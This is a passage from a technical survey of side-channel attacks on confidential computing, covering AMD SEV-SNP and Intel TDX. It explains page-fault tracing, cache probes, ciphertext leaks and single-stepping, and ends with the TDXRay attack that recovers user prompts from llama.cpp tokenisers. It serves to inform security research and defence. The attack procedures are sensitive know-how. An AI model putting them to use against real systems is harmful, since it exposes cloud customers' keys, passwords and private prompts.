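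Noise in a cache attack comes from other programs and from the victim's own accesses before and after the one the attacker wants to observe. Another customer on the same cloud machine has little control over either, but Hähnel and colleagues point out that an operating system can remove much of it. The operating system can keep other programs from running and can switch off prefetching, in which the processor loads data before a program requests it.

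Page faults let the host choose when to measure. Suppose a program calls a function on page 20 that looks up a secret in a table, and then continues on page 21. The host blocks access to both pages. At the fault on page 20, it fills the cache with its own data, restores access to the page and lets the program continue. At the fault on page 21, it checks which cache sets have changed. The program runs only one short function between the two faults, so the host can more easily distinguish the table lookup from other memory accesses.

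With these advantages, Hähnel and colleagues needed only one run of the target. They repeated the earlier attack on the image library libjpeg and extracted images with about a hundred times as much information as page faults had provided.

They also attacked VC3, a system that runs large data-processing jobs inside SGX enclaves. VC3 was a harder target because its own code occupied only 13 pages and the attackers assumed no knowledge of the customer's code that it ran. VC3 groups results in a hash table, where a number computed from each item, its hash value, determines the item's position. In a job that counts the words in a document, each item is a word. The host learns each word's length from the timer and something about its hash value from the cache. Both measurements come from VC3's code, so the host doesn't need to understand the customer's. Word length alone would leave thousands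 of candidates, so the host lists the dictionary words that match both measurements and uses the matches for neighbouring words to choose between them.

### When ciphertext repeats

All these channels depend on which addresses a program uses or how long it runs. Ciphertext can reveal something about the values it encrypts, even if the addresses and timing are always the same.

AMD's processors encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes. For a block with contents *M* at physical address *P*, the ciphertext is

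*C* = Enc(*M* ⊕ *T*(*P*)) ⊕ *T*(*P*).

Enc is AES encryption with the virtual machine's key, *T*(*P*) is a mask computed from the address, and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. Because of the mask, the same contents produce different ciphertexts at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes with time, so the same contents at the same address always produce the same ciphertext.

*CIPHERSTEAL*, by Yuan, Liu and colleagues, describes an attack on neural network inputs and explains why processor designers accept memory encryption that produces repeated ciphertexts. The processor needs to read any block without decrypting its neighbours, so it cannot make each block's encryption depend on the one before. A counter that changed with every write would prevent the repetition, but the counters for a large memory would take up a lot of space.

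Suppose a program sets a variable to 0 and then stores the secret bits 1, 0, 1, 1 in it, one after another. The other bytes in the block stay the same. With each ciphertext shortened to two characters, the hypervisor might see:

| Write | Value stored | Ciphertext |
|---|---:|---|
| Start | 0 | 5E |
| First bit | 1 | C1 |
| Second bit | 0 | 5E |
| Third bit | 1 | C1 |
| Fourth bit | 1 | C1 |

The hypervisor cannot decrypt 5E or C1, but it can see that there are only two values. If it knows from the program's code that the variable starts at 0, it can infer that 5E means 0 and C1 means 1, and read the secret. Otherwise, the secret could be either 1011 or 0100. Writing the fourth bit leaves the ciphertext unchanged, so the hypervisor also has to know that a write took place, which it can learn through page faults or single-stepping. Reading a variable does not change its ciphertext, so this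 channel reveals only writes.

Constant-time code, the usual defence against timing and cache attacks, does not protect against this channel, as Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues say in *Cipherfix*. Suppose a program must keep a new result only if a secret bit is 1. To avoid a visible branch, it always writes to the same address, storing either the new result or the old value again. It executes the same instructions in both cases, but the ciphertext changes only if the program stores a new result that differs from the old value. AMD's advice to use constant-time algorithms is therefore insufficient on processors where the hypervisor can read the ciphertext.

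### CipherLeaks: register values at every stop

Li, Zhang and colleagues (*CIPHERLEAKS*, 2021) used repeated ciphertext to break constant-time cryptography on AMD's confidential VMs. They targeted the memory where the processor saves a VM's registers whenever it returns control to the hypervisor. The processor always writes them to the same address, and the hypervisor can force as many stops as it needs. The hypervisor builds a dictionary of ciphertexts whose register values it can work out, then looks up later ciphertexts in that dictionary.

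The layout of the saved registers made this easier. A lecture by Neela (2025) lists the registers in each block. The instruction pointer, which shows where the program is, shares a block with the processor's status flags. RAX, which normally holds a function's result, is the only register listed in its block. If a function returns a key one bit at a time, that block therefore takes one of two values when encrypted, as in the example above.

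The attack recovered secrets from the constant-time RSA and ECDSA code in OpenSSL. AMD responded by combining the registers with a fresh random value before each save, so that equal register values no longer produce equal ciphertexts. That protects the save area but not the rest of memory. *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP*, by Li, Wilke and colleagues, showed that the same leak can occur on any page, including pages that hold the operating system's data or a program's local variables.

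### Heracles: guessing values that never repeat

A hypervisor that only watches ciphertext cannot learn a value that appears only once. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) overcomes this limit on SEV-SNP by testing guesses. The attack works because the hypervisor can read ciphertext, the address mask stays the same for the life of the virtual machine, and the hypervisor can have encrypted pages moved to other physical addresses. Cloud providers need to move pages to manage memory efficiently, and the AMD Secure Processor does this by re-encrypting each page for its new address.

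The hypervisor records the ciphertext of a secret block and has the page moved away. It then sends the virtual machine a network packet containing a guess, which the guest's operating system stores in private memory. The hypervisor has that page moved to the address where the secret was, so the guess is now encrypted with the same key and mask as the secret was. If the new ciphertext matches the recorded one, the guess was right. The guest does not notice the moves because its page numbers stay the same.

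A block of 16 unknown bytes has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try. But programs often fill a block one byte at a time. When a user types a password, for instance, the program may add each character to a buffer that starts as all zeros. If the hypervisor stops the program after the first character, only one byte is unknown, and 256 guesses are enough to find it. The hypervisor can then guess the second byte the same way, and so on, so a whole block takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. If it misses a step and two bytes change at once, it may need up to 65,536 guesses for that pair.

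Schlüter and colleagues recovered passwords typed into `sudo`, the Linux command for administrator access, and text typed into Bash, the standard Linux command line. They also reconstructed the secret exponent in mbedTLS, a cryptographic library, and targeted a login cookie on a small web server. The cookie arrives all at once, but the attacker can push it into the next block one byte at a time by sending requests with different amounts of text in front of it.

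Copies inside Linux were harder to exploit because the processor moved up to 96 bytes in one uninterruptible step. The team marked the memory as uncacheable in the nested page table, which made the processor go back to copying single bytes and let them single-step the copy. In a test with almost 2.5 million steps, only 12 moved two bytes instead of one. The attacker must also know what the destination contained before the copy. Over 80% of the Linux copies larger than 64 bytes that the team recorded went to zero-filled buffers.

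The team ran the experiments on an AMD EPYC 7313 server processor and confirmed that page moving also worked on two newer models. Recovering a random byte took 1.3 seconds on average, and they estimated 6.5 seconds for a 16-character password. The program has to wait while the hypervisor tries guesses, but the hypervisor can record all the ciphertexts first and guess later, when no user is connected.

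At 1.3 seconds per byte, copying 2 gigabytes of model weights would take more than 80 years, but copying a 32-byte encryption key would take about 42 seconds. Schlüter and colleagues found that Linux copies disk-encryption keys into a zeroed buffer, which makes them suitable targets. If the weights are on an encrypted disk, an operator who obtains the key can decrypt them.

Removing any one of the three features would stop the attack, and AMD has published options for restricting page moves and the hypervisor's view of ciphertext.

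The table compares these channels with the page-level ones. An operator can combine them, and most of the finer attacks rely on page faults to find the right moment.

| Channel | Smallest unit seen | What leaks | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page faults | 4,096-byte page | Reads, writes and code execution | Page permissions |
| Accessed and dirty bits | 4,096-byte page | Reads, writes and code execution; the dirty bit marks writes | The page table, and interrupts to establish the order |
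| Instruction counting | One instruction, without an address | Length of the path through the code | The timer and the page table |
| Interrupt delay | One instruction, without an address | Duration of each instruction | The timer, with precise single-stepping |
| Prime+Probe | 64-byte line position, without the page | Reads, writes and code execution | A shared cache; control of scheduling reduces noise |
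| Flush+Reload and Cohere+Reload | One 64-byte line | Reads, writes and code execution | Access to the same line, in encrypted form for Cohere+Reload |
| Watching ciphertext | 16-byte block | Writes, and whether a value repeats | Read access to ciphertext, and stops that mark each write |
| Heracles | One byte, if the rest of its 16-byte block is known | The value written | Read access to ciphertext, page moves, and a way to send data into the virtual machine |

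## Do Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP close these channels?

TDX and SEV-SNP close only some of these channels. TDX hides ciphertext from the host and makes single-stepping difficult, and newer AMD processors can also hide ciphertext. But on both platforms, the host can still record which pages a guest uses and take measurements from the shared caches. Under TDX, it records page use through an interface that Intel built for ordinary memory management.

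### What each platform takes away from the host

Under SEV-SNP, the hypervisor still edits the nested page table, so it can withdraw access to a guest's page and wait for the fault. SEV-SNP only stops it from swapping in a different physical page unnoticed. Asad and colleagues note that AMD's earlier SEV and SEV-ES had no defence against such swaps.

Intel's design goes further because the TDX module controls the nested page table for private pages, so the hypervisor cannot change permissions in that table or read its accessed and dirty bits.

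TDX also hides ciphertext. When the host reads private memory, it gets zeros. This protection is part of the basic design and applies to every guest.

Ciphertext hiding on AMD's processors depends on the generation and the settings. SEV-SNP first appeared in the third-generation EPYC processors, code-named Milan. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), which mainly concerns forged attestation on Milan, lists ciphertext hiding among the features that AMD added later. According to AMD's bulletin on SNPeek, Zen 5 has it. When the feature is on, the host can no longer read the ciphertext, which stops both the dictionary attack CipherLeaks and the guessing attack Heracles. But the platform has to enable it, so a customer who never checks may be running without it. According to Asad and colleagues, a customer can require it in the guest's launch policy, and the attestation report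 shows whether it is active.

The platforms also differ in how they handle performance counters, which count events such as executed instructions and branches, mainly to help programmers find slow code. In a lecture, Neela explains that Intel disables these counters while an enclave or a TDX guest runs, whereas AMD's keep reporting accurate values for confidential VMs. *CounterSEVeillance*, an attack by Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues, uses them to determine whether the guest took each branch. Suppose a program checks a six-digit code and stops at the first wrong digit. The counters show how many digits were right, so someone who can submit guesses can find the code one digit at a time, in at most 60 attempts instead of up to a million. According to SecurityWeek, AMD responded that SEV does not protect performance counters.

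Newer AMD processors can virtualise the counters, which hides the guest's counts from the hypervisor. This feature is also optional, and the attestation report does not directly cover it, so a remote user cannot check it as easily as they can check ciphertext hiding.

The two designs differ most on single-stepping. On AMD's processors, a timer interrupt passes control directly to the hypervisor. Wilke and colleagues, who built the SEV-Step framework, note that SEV has no trusted layer between the hypervisor and the guest. They knew of no countermeasure in 2023, and *Obelix* (2025), a paper on obfuscating programs inside TEEs, reported that none had yet been proposed. TDX does have such a layer, the TDX module, which receives the interrupt first.

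| What the host might try | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the nested page table | Only by request to the TDX module | Yes, but the guest can detect remapped pages |
| Read ciphertext | No, it gets zeros | Yes, unless ciphertext hiding is on (Zen 5, optional) |
| Read the guest's performance counters | No, Intel disables them | Yes, unless the platform virtualises them (Zen 5, optional) |
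| Single-step the guest | The TDX module tries to detect and prevent it | Yes |
| Measure shared caches | Yes | Yes |

### How the host gets the page trace back

The hypervisor still manages the machine's memory under TDX. Before it can move a page to disk, or a running guest to another machine, it has to stop the guest from using the pages involved. The TDX module therefore lets the hypervisor block a range of guest pages and unblock them later. The guest cannot read a blocked page, write to it or execute code on it. The hypervisor can also have the module clear the processor's stored address translations, so that the guest cannot keep using a page through an old one.

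Hornetz and colleagues used this interface to build SEPTrace, an attack that works like the original controlled-channel attack but sends requests to Intel's module instead of editing the page table. When the guest uses a blocked page, the processor stops the guest, and the module passes the page number to the hypervisor so that it can resolve the problem. The hypervisor records the number, unblocks that page and blocks the previous one again. This again produces an exact, ordered list of the pages the guest uses.

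The list is slightly less detailed than the one an operator can get on AMD's processors, because the TDX module removes read, write and execute permissions together. The hypervisor cannot remove only write or execute permission. It also receives guest page numbers, not the virtual addresses it would receive with an enclave, so the operator has to find out which guest page holds the target data.

The interface also lets the hypervisor have the module merge 4-kilobyte pages into 2-megabyte blocks and split them again, which makes that search faster. The guests in the experiments had 8 gigabytes of memory, which is about two million small pages but only 4,096 large blocks. An attacker can watch the large blocks first, find one that the guest uses at a moment of interest, and then split it into 512 small pages and watch those.

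Google security reviewers had already warned in 2023 that TDX's blocking interface could replace ordinary page faults, but they had no TDX hardware to test it on. Intel currently offers no way to disable the interface, even for guests that never move between machines. Hornetz and colleagues suggest letting a guest mark certain pages so that their mapping and permissions stay fixed while it runs. *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, proposes removing the blocking requests or restricting the pages they apply to. Either change would limit the operator's ability to move memory, which the interface exists to allow.

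### Three ways to detect a single cache line

Hornetz and colleagues also found three ways to see which 64-byte line within a page the guest has used. All three work because the host can refer to a guest's memory even though it cannot read the contents.

In TDX, the upper bits of a physical address contain the number of an encryption key. The host can read the guest's physical memory with a different key number, but it gets zeros back. However, the processor does not keep copies of the same cache line under two key numbers at the same time, so if the guest's copy is in a cache, the processor has to remove it before completing the host's read.

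*Load+Probe* measures how long the read takes, which is about 350 clock ticks if the guest has not used the line. If the guest has read the line, it takes over 150 ticks longer on one of the processors tested, a Xeon 6736P. It takes longer still if the guest has written to the line, probably because the processor must first save the changed data to memory. A slow read therefore indicates that the guest used the data, whereas in most cache attacks a fast read does.

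Unlike Prime+Probe, Load+Probe detects accesses only to the exact cache line the host targets. The host can also run it from a different core, without stopping the guest. Load+Probe distinguishes reads from writes, so the host can tell pages with fixed contents, such as code, from pages that the program changes.

Other factors, such as changes in the processor's clock speed, also affect timing, so the team looked for a cleaner signal. They tested 411 performance-counter events on one processor and 436 on another, and found some that increase by exactly one if the guest has used the line and otherwise stay the same. Intel disables the counters for TDX guests, but this does not prevent the leak because the host counts the effects of its own read.

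*TSX-Probe* relies on transactional memory instead of a clock or a counter. T-SGX used the same feature to hide page faults from the operating system. The host puts its read inside a transaction, which fails if the guest's copy of the line is in the core's smallest cache and completes otherwise. The host has to run on the same core as the guest, which is easy to arrange because the host's fault handler takes over that core whenever the guest stops for a blocked page.

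*MWAIT-Probe* uses an instruction that puts a processor core to sleep until something accesses a chosen line of memory. The instruction monitors the physical address regardless of the key number, so a sleeping host core wakes when the guest uses the line. Unrelated interrupts also wake the core, which makes the attack less reliable, but the attack causes no page faults and barely slows the guest. The host also learns when the access happens, so it can start another measurement, such as one of power consumption, at the right moment.

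| Technique | Smallest unit | Works from another core | Tells reads from writes | Marks the moment of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEPTrace | 4,096-byte page | Yes | No | Yes |
| Load+Probe | 64-byte line | Yes | Yes | No |
| TSX-Probe | 64-byte line | No | No | No |
| MWAIT-Probe | 64-byte line | Yes | No | Yes |

The tool TDXRay combines the page trace with Load+Probe or TSX-Probe. It blocks the page of interest and waits for the guest to use it. It then unblocks that page and blocks a second one that the guest is known to need soon afterwards. When the guest stops at the second page, TDXRay checks all 64 cache lines of the first. Very little code runs in between, so the cache still reflects what the guest did on the first page. The guest needs no modification and cannot prevent the measurement.

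Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) report on their project page that all three Xeon generations they tested, from Sapphire Rapids to Granite Rapids, are affected. They propose letting both copies of a line stay in the cache, so that the host's read no longer disturbs the guest's copy, or making the host's reads of private memory always take as long as a cache miss. Both remedies require new hardware.

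### What the AES test measured

Hornetz and colleagues compared the cache techniques by attacking OpenSSL's version of AES that looks up values in tables. OpenSSL disables this version by default because it is known to leak, but researchers often use it as a benchmark. The test is a better guide to the quality of the measurements than to the safety of AES in normal use.

The program combines a message byte with a key byte to get the position of its first table lookup, as in the Libgcrypt code that Shinde and colleagues attacked. The table's 256 entries fill 16 cache lines, with 16 entries in each, so the first four bits of the position determine the line. Suppose the key byte is 1010 0111 and the attacker chooses the message byte 0011 0000. Combining them bit by bit gives 1001 0111, so the program uses line 1001, or line 9. The attacker knows the 0011 and observes the 1001, and combining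 these in the same way gives 1010, the first half of the key byte. The second half affects only the position within the line, which a cache attack does not reveal.

One encryption is not enough, because AES uses the same table dozens of times and touches most of its lines. The attacker therefore repeats the measurement with the same first message byte and looks for the line that the program uses most consistently. The team ran each attack 1,000 times on the Xeon 6736P:

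| Technique | Encryptions per value of the message byte | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TSX-Probe | 100 | 100% | 89 ms |
| Load+Probe with a performance counter | 100 | 100% | 170 ms |
| Load+Probe with ordinary timing | 2,000 | 99.4% | 1.84 s |
| MWAIT-Probe | 5,000 | 97.7% | 239 ms |

MWAIT-Probe needed the most encryptions but was faster than ordinary timing because it causes no page faults. However, it occupied 16 processor cores, one for each line of the table.

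The team claims in the paper's abstract and on the project page that the attack recovers the secret key, but the experiment recovers only part of the first key byte. Each cache line holds 16 table entries, so that part is at most four bits of a key that has at least 128. An attacker could repeat the procedure for other bytes, but would need a further step to recover the half of each byte that the cache line hides. The team also assumed that the attacker had already located the table in memory.

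In a separate attack on TDX, Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues recovered a full AES key from a table-based AES program after observing 8,986 encryptions (*TDXploit*, 2025). They found that the instruction for removing a line from the cache ignores the key number, as the sleep instruction does. The host can therefore remove any line of a guest's memory from the cache and time the removal, which takes a different amount of time if the line was cached. This method is called Flush+Flush.

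The AES results matter here mainly because the measurements had so little noise. A method that needs thousands of repetitions is of limited use against a prompt, which the program may process only once. TSX-Probe was precise enough for Hornetz and colleagues to then recover users' prompts from single observations.

### Intel's defence against single-stepping

The TDX module cannot simply refuse timer interrupts, because the host needs them to share the processor among its guests, so it has to distinguish attacks from ordinary scheduling. *TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) describes the two checks that the module originally made after each interrupt. The module treated the interrupt as harmless if the guest had moved forward in its code by more than twice the length of the longest possible instruction, or if enough time had passed since the guest resumed (the threshold was 4,096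 clock ticks in version 1.5). If neither condition held, the module blocked all interrupts and let the guest execute a random number of further instructions, between 1 and 32, before it returned control to the hypervisor.

The host could defeat the time check because the clock ticks at a constant rate, while the host sets the speed of the processor core. Wilke and colleagues slowed a 2,800 MHz core to 800 MHz. If the clock ticks at the normal 2,800 MHz, 4,096 ticks correspond to only about 1,170 cycles of work on the slowed core (4,096 × 800 / 2,800). Entering the guest, executing one instruction and leaving again took longer than that, so the module treated every step as harmless. The team stepped through 1.26 million instructions without skipping any. The guest made no progress in 0.8% of the attempts, and the host could recognise these from the cache.

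Their other attack, StumbleStepping, works even when the defence activates as intended. The module executes the random number of extra instructions by entering the guest again for each one. Every entry uses a record in memory that contains the guest's registers. The host cannot read this record, but it can detect from another core when one of the record's cache lines is accessed, which happened twice per entry. If the host detects 14 accesses, it can tell that the guest has executed 7 instructions, which is the count the defence is supposed to hide.

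These counts are less precise than those from single-stepping. When two paths through a program differ by only a couple of instructions, the attacker has to average over several runs. The attacker also cannot stop the guest at a chosen instruction. But a page fault ends the module's extra instructions early, so the attacker can block pages to mark where a count begins and ends.

Wilke and colleagues used the two techniques to extract ECDSA signing keys from the cryptographic libraries wolfSSL and OpenSSL. For each signature, both libraries picked a long random number and reduced it to the permitted range using a loop. The number of passes through the loop leaked information about the leading bits of the secret result, and the amount depended on the elliptic curve. On the curve secp160r1, it could reveal 15 bits, but only in about 15 of every million signatures from wolfSSL. An earlier team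 had noticed the leak and judged it too small to exploit.

Intel says in its announcement, *TDXDown* (2024), that it fixed the single-stepping problem in version 1.5.06 of the module. It rated the severity as low, at 2.5 out of 10. It considered StumbleStepping outside the scope of the defence and pointed out that the weaknesses in the two libraries exist independently of TDX. That is correct, since the instruction count of a program that always takes the same path tells an attacker nothing useful. But even these widely used cryptographic libraries, whose developers know about side channels, had such weaknesses, and most of the code in a model server has not had the same scrutiny.

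According to Hornetz and colleagues, the corrected module stopped relying on the clock and used performance counters to check how many instructions the guest had executed. *TDXploit* also showed how to bypass this check. All guests on the same core share the state of the generator that sets the random number of extra instructions. An operator can start their own TDX guest on that core, use it to work out the generator's state, and predict how many instructions the victim will execute. The operator can also influence the generator so that the victim executes exactly one. Rauscher and colleagues achieved an accuracy of over 99.99%, higher than without any defence.

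The attack takes 3.7 milliseconds per step, so stepping through a million instructions takes over an hour. Hornetz and colleagues therefore left single-stepping out of TDXRay, arguing that a simple time limit would expose it. They also report that Intel plans to fix the flaw. The slowness matters less when a short piece of code handles the secret. Rauscher and colleagues combined single-stepping with Flush+Flush to recover a one-time-password generator's secret from a single run.

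Intel calls the defence "defense-in-depth", meaning an additional obstacle rather than a guarantee, and Google uses the same term in its review of TDX 1.5. The description fits because counting instructions is much harder for an operator on TDX than on AMD's processors, but researchers found twice in two years that it was feasible.

### What T-Time and SNPeek add

An operator can also learn about a guest by timing it between page faults. In the earlier example, the two functions are on the same page and produce the same page trace, but the one with five instructions should take slightly longer than the one with two. T-Time, an attack on TDX that Lee, Kim and colleagues published in 2025, combines the controlled channel with timing. A few instructions make only a tiny difference in time, so the attack removes data from the cache to make the difference larger.

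According to *T-time attack analysis*, another post on the Flashbots forum, the host has to install a modified hypervisor and its own kernel modules, and assign the guest to a fixed core. An operator can meet all of these conditions, but an ordinary customer on the same machine can't. T-Time succeeded against software libraries with vulnerable code, and the libraries' maintainers then issued fixes. Intel told the researchers "no further actions required".

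Zhang, Cheu and colleagues developed SNPeek, the toolkit that AMD's bulletin addresses, to study privacy applications running in SEV-SNP guests. They have also demonstrated Prime+Probe against SEV. Hornetz and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SNPeek, observe that page-access patterns remain visible on SEV-SNP because AMD excludes them from its threat model.

An operator needs few of the workarounds on SEV-SNP that TDX requires. The hypervisor can cause page faults directly, single-step the guest without first getting around a trusted module, and use Cohere+Reload to detect accesses to individual cache lines. The two Zen 5 features that AMD recommends in response to SNPeek do not prevent the page faults or the single-stepping. Ciphertext hiding may not be enough to conceal cache activity either. Intel's processors already return zeros to the host instead of ciphertext, but Load+Probe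 still works on them because it relies on how long the read takes, not on the data returned.

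## Can the operator recover the text that users send to a model?

On a small test server, the operator can recover much of the text that users send. Hornetz and colleagues used TDXRay to read prompts from a language model in a TDX guest. They recovered more than half of their test questions perfectly from a single observation of each. The attack targets the tokeniser's vocabulary lookups.

### Why the tokeniser leaks

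A tokeniser looks up each text fragment's number in a vocabulary that may have over 100,000 entries. Comparing the fragment with every entry would be slow, so the tokeniser uses a *hash table*. It computes another number from the fragment's characters to select one of many short lists, called buckets, then goes through that list's entries, called nodes, until it finds the fragment. The text determines both the bucket and the node where the search stops, so an observer who knows where the nodes are in memory can work out which fragment was looked up.

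Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a tokeniser works directly on the prompt, so a leak from it gives the attacker text rather than intermediate values that still need interpreting. Their paper, *OTRO*, is about a tokeniser that hides its memory accesses.

Hornetz and colleagues illustrate the lookup with "Hello World". The tokeniser treats this as two tokens, "Hello" and "_World", where the underscore stands for the space. "Hello" belongs to bucket 2,813, whose first node holds "PAINT" and whose second holds "Hello". The program reads "PAINT", finds no match, moves on to "Hello" and stops. "_World" is the third node in bucket 3,642. After each lookup, the program uses another page that has nothing to do with the vocabulary, and TDXRay uses this page to tell where one lookup ends and the next begins. With letters in place of the page numbers, the host's record looks like this:

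| Lookup | Page | Tokens at the cache lines used (bucket) |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | "PAINT" (2,813) |
| First | B | "Hello" (2,813) or "fection" (1,712) |
| Second | C | "_Gener" (3,642) or "ledge" (5,214) |
| Second | D | "thereum" (3,642) |
| Second | E | "_World" (3,642) or "PE" (6,324) |

The last page of each lookup should contain the token from the prompt, but the cache lines used there can match more than one node. On page B, they match both "Hello" and "fection". The hash function is public, so the attacker can compute every token's bucket. A lookup stays within one bucket, and page A shows that this one was in bucket 2,813. Only "Hello" is in that bucket, so it must be the token. The same reasoning gives "_World" for the second lookup.

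If the token is the first node in its bucket, the program stops after one page, so the attacker has no earlier nodes from which to identify the bucket. The attacker then picks the candidate closest to the start of the page, which is usually correct.

The tokeniser also looks up fragments that are not in the vocabulary. When it does, it reads to the end of the bucket, and the attack wrongly reports the last token in that bucket. For the prompt "Please reverse 'dlroW olleH'", the program in the experiments looked up dozens of strings, including "leas" and "lro". But many tokenisers divide a whole line or sentence into valid tokens before looking up their numbers in order. The record therefore also contains an unbroken run of the right tokens: "Please", " reverse", " '", "dl", "ro" and so on. The team used GPT5-nano, a general-purpose language model, to pick out this run.

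### Finding the vocabulary in memory

The attacker must first find out which guest page holds which tokens. Hornetz and colleagues attacked llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running language models. For a given vocabulary, llama.cpp always lays out the nodes identically in virtual memory, so the attacker can study the layout on their own copy. The guest's operating system scatters these pages across its physical memory, but each node keeps its position within its page. An attacker who finds the page that holds one token therefore also knows where all the other tokens on that page are. Llama 3.2's 128,256 tokens occupy 2,175 pages, so the attacker has to find only 2,175 tokens, one per page.

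The operator finds the memory page that the program uses for a given token by sending prompts to the model as a user would. TDXRay first narrows the search to the large memory blocks where these prompts cause activity. For each page it wants to find, the operator chooses one token and sends three prompts. The first repeats the token about ten times, the second repeats it about twenty times, and the third repeats a different token ten times. The program should use the right page about twice as often for the second prompt as for the first, and not at all for the third. Typically three pages fit this pattern, and the operator identifies the right one from the order in which the program uses them. The page that marks the end of each lookup is easy to find because it regularly appears in the record soon after a known token.

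This took about ten seconds per page, or six hours in total, with close to 100% accuracy. It needed roughly 4,000 prompts, since the third prompt for one token can also serve for another. The team propose testing 50 tokens in a single prompt, which would cut the number to about 120. The results stay valid until the server process restarts, so the operator can use them on every prompt that arrives before then.

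### What the attack recovered

The victim program accepted prompts over a network and ran llama.cpp in a TDX guest on a Xeon 6736P. The guest had one virtual core and 8 gigabytes of memory, and both the tokeniser and the model ran on the CPU. The team tested two small models with a billion weights each, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3. In all the tests below, the team assumed that the operator had already located the vocabulary.

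In the first test, the victim processed 500 single-sentence questions from a public dataset, once each. The team scored each recovered question by the number of single-character changes needed to turn it into the original, relative to the length of the longer of the two. For example, a 50-character question with four wrong characters scores 92%.

The second test used 500 invented customer profiles with names, addresses, US Social Security numbers and card details. An item counted as recovered only if it appeared exactly in the attack's raw output.

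| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 128,256 | 262,144 |
| Questions: average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions: recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions: similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Questions: average tokenising time under attack | 62.1 ms | 346 ms |
| Profiles: Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Profiles: card number, expiry date and security code all recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

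The profiles are more convincing evidence than the first test, in which GPT5-nano cleaned up the output. A language model may replace a damaged word with a likely one, and GPT5-nano may have seen the questions in training because they are public. Neither can help with a random card number, and the team did not use GPT5-nano for the profiles. The strict scoring also counted some readable results as failures. Home addresses had lower recovery rates, partly because a longer item is more likely to contain an error, but many of these errors were trivial. With Llama 3.2, for instance, "Ave." often became "Ave/", which would not mislead a human reader.

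### What the operator needs

The attacker needs to know the model's vocabulary but not its weights. Hornetz and colleagues argue that this is rarely an obstacle, because developers usually adapt a public model and keep its vocabulary. Encrypting the weights therefore doesn't protect the prompts. The attack as presented would not work against a model with a private vocabulary.

The operator must also be able to send prompts to the server under attack. The operator can open an account on a public chat service, but a large service spreads requests over many machines, and the operator's prompts have to reach the right one. If only one company's staff can use the model, the operator may have no account to use.

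Other tokenisers may make the vocabulary harder to locate. Hugging Face's library arranges its tables at random each time the server starts. Hornetz and colleagues think that an attacker would first have to recover this arrangement if it were random and secret, but they do not consider it a complete defence. Lee and colleagues say that it gives no real protection, because the arrangement stays fixed while the server runs and the operator can learn it by sending chosen prompts. They cite the TDXRay experiment as evidence, but that experiment relied on a predictable layout, which revealed about 59 tokens for each page found. Locating all 128,256 tokens separately, at ten seconds each, would take the operator about 15 days. Testing many tokens per prompt would shorten this considerably, so randomisation probably delays the attack more than it prevents it.

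Lee and colleagues describe a second leak in such tokenisers. Many of them start with single characters and repeatedly join neighbouring pairs, using a table of permitted merges. For "_BPE", the program looks up the pairs "_" and "B", "B" and "P", and "P" and "E". If it next looks up a pair that begins with "_B", it must have joined "_" and "B" in the previous step. The rules are public and always give the same result, so an attacker who sees which table entries the program reads can replay the merges and recover the tokens.

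### Would it work on a busy server?

Hornetz and colleagues report no test with several virtual cores or with overlapping requests, and a commercial server normally has both. TDXRay unblocks a page when the guest needs it, and while the page is open, a second core could use it without stopping the guest, so the host would miss that access. TSX-Probe, the default cache probe, monitors only the cache of the core it runs on. If two cores tokenised prompts from different users at the same time, their lookups would also mix in one record, and the host would have to separate them.

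The operator can respond because the host decides when each virtual core runs. For example, the operator could let only one core run whenever a prompt arrives, but this would slow the service for everyone. No one knows how much text an operator could still recover under these conditions.

Longer prompts could also expose the attack. The test questions were single sentences, whereas a chat service may send the model the whole conversation so far, along with the developer's instructions. If tokenising time grew in proportion to length, a prompt a hundred times as long as a test question would take about 6 seconds to tokenise with Llama 3.2 and 35 with Gemma 3. Users would probably notice such delays, although they might not suspect an attack.

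Moving the model to a confidential GPU would not by itself prevent the attack, because the tokeniser would usually still run on the CPU. However, the published experiments used no GPU and covered only Intel's processors. In its bulletin on TDXRay, AMD takes the same position on the techniques as in its bulletin on SNPeek.

The experiments did not involve any production service. The team notified Intel in November 2025, along with Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, which all publicly rely on confidential computing for private AI services.

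### Reading the model's reply

The program also turns the model's output tokens back into text. This is simpler than tokenising because the program can use the token number directly as a position in an array. In llama.cpp, each array entry takes up 40 bytes. Suppose the array starts at the beginning of a 64-byte cache line and the program reads the whole entry. The first entry lies in line 0, the second spans lines 0 and 1, and the third lies in line 1. Every entry uses a different line or pair of lines, so the host could identify the token exactly. Hornetz and colleagues describe this possibility but did not test it.

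*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) showed that replies leak in this way on ordinary laptops and desktop computers. The attacker is an unprivileged program that shares a processor core with the model server. It uses Flush+Reload on the tokeniser's code to detect when the server converts a token, and Prime+Probe to see which cache sets the conversion touched. Several tokens can leave similar traces, so the researchers grouped such tokens and trained a language model to choose between them from context. They recovered the meaning of replies from several kinds of model, including one that served OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant.

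The first of these probes would fail against a confidential VM because the attacker cannot share the guest's copy of the code. But the host can detect the conversion by blocking access to the page that contains the code. Weiss and colleagues also list Hugging Face's tokeniser as vulnerable, even though its layout is random. They learn the layout by sending their own prompts to the running server, and their success supports Lee and colleagues' view of randomisation.

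### Attacks on the embedding table

In 2025, two teams recovered text by watching which rows of the embedding table a model used. Neither team attacked a TEE. Both ran an ordinary program on the same machine as the model server and used Flush+Reload on memory that the program shared with the server.

The sharing happens because many servers map the model file into memory instead of copying it. When another program maps the same file, the operating system gives both programs the same physical pages. The spy program can then monitor which rows of the table the server reads, which reveals the tokens of both the prompt and the reply.

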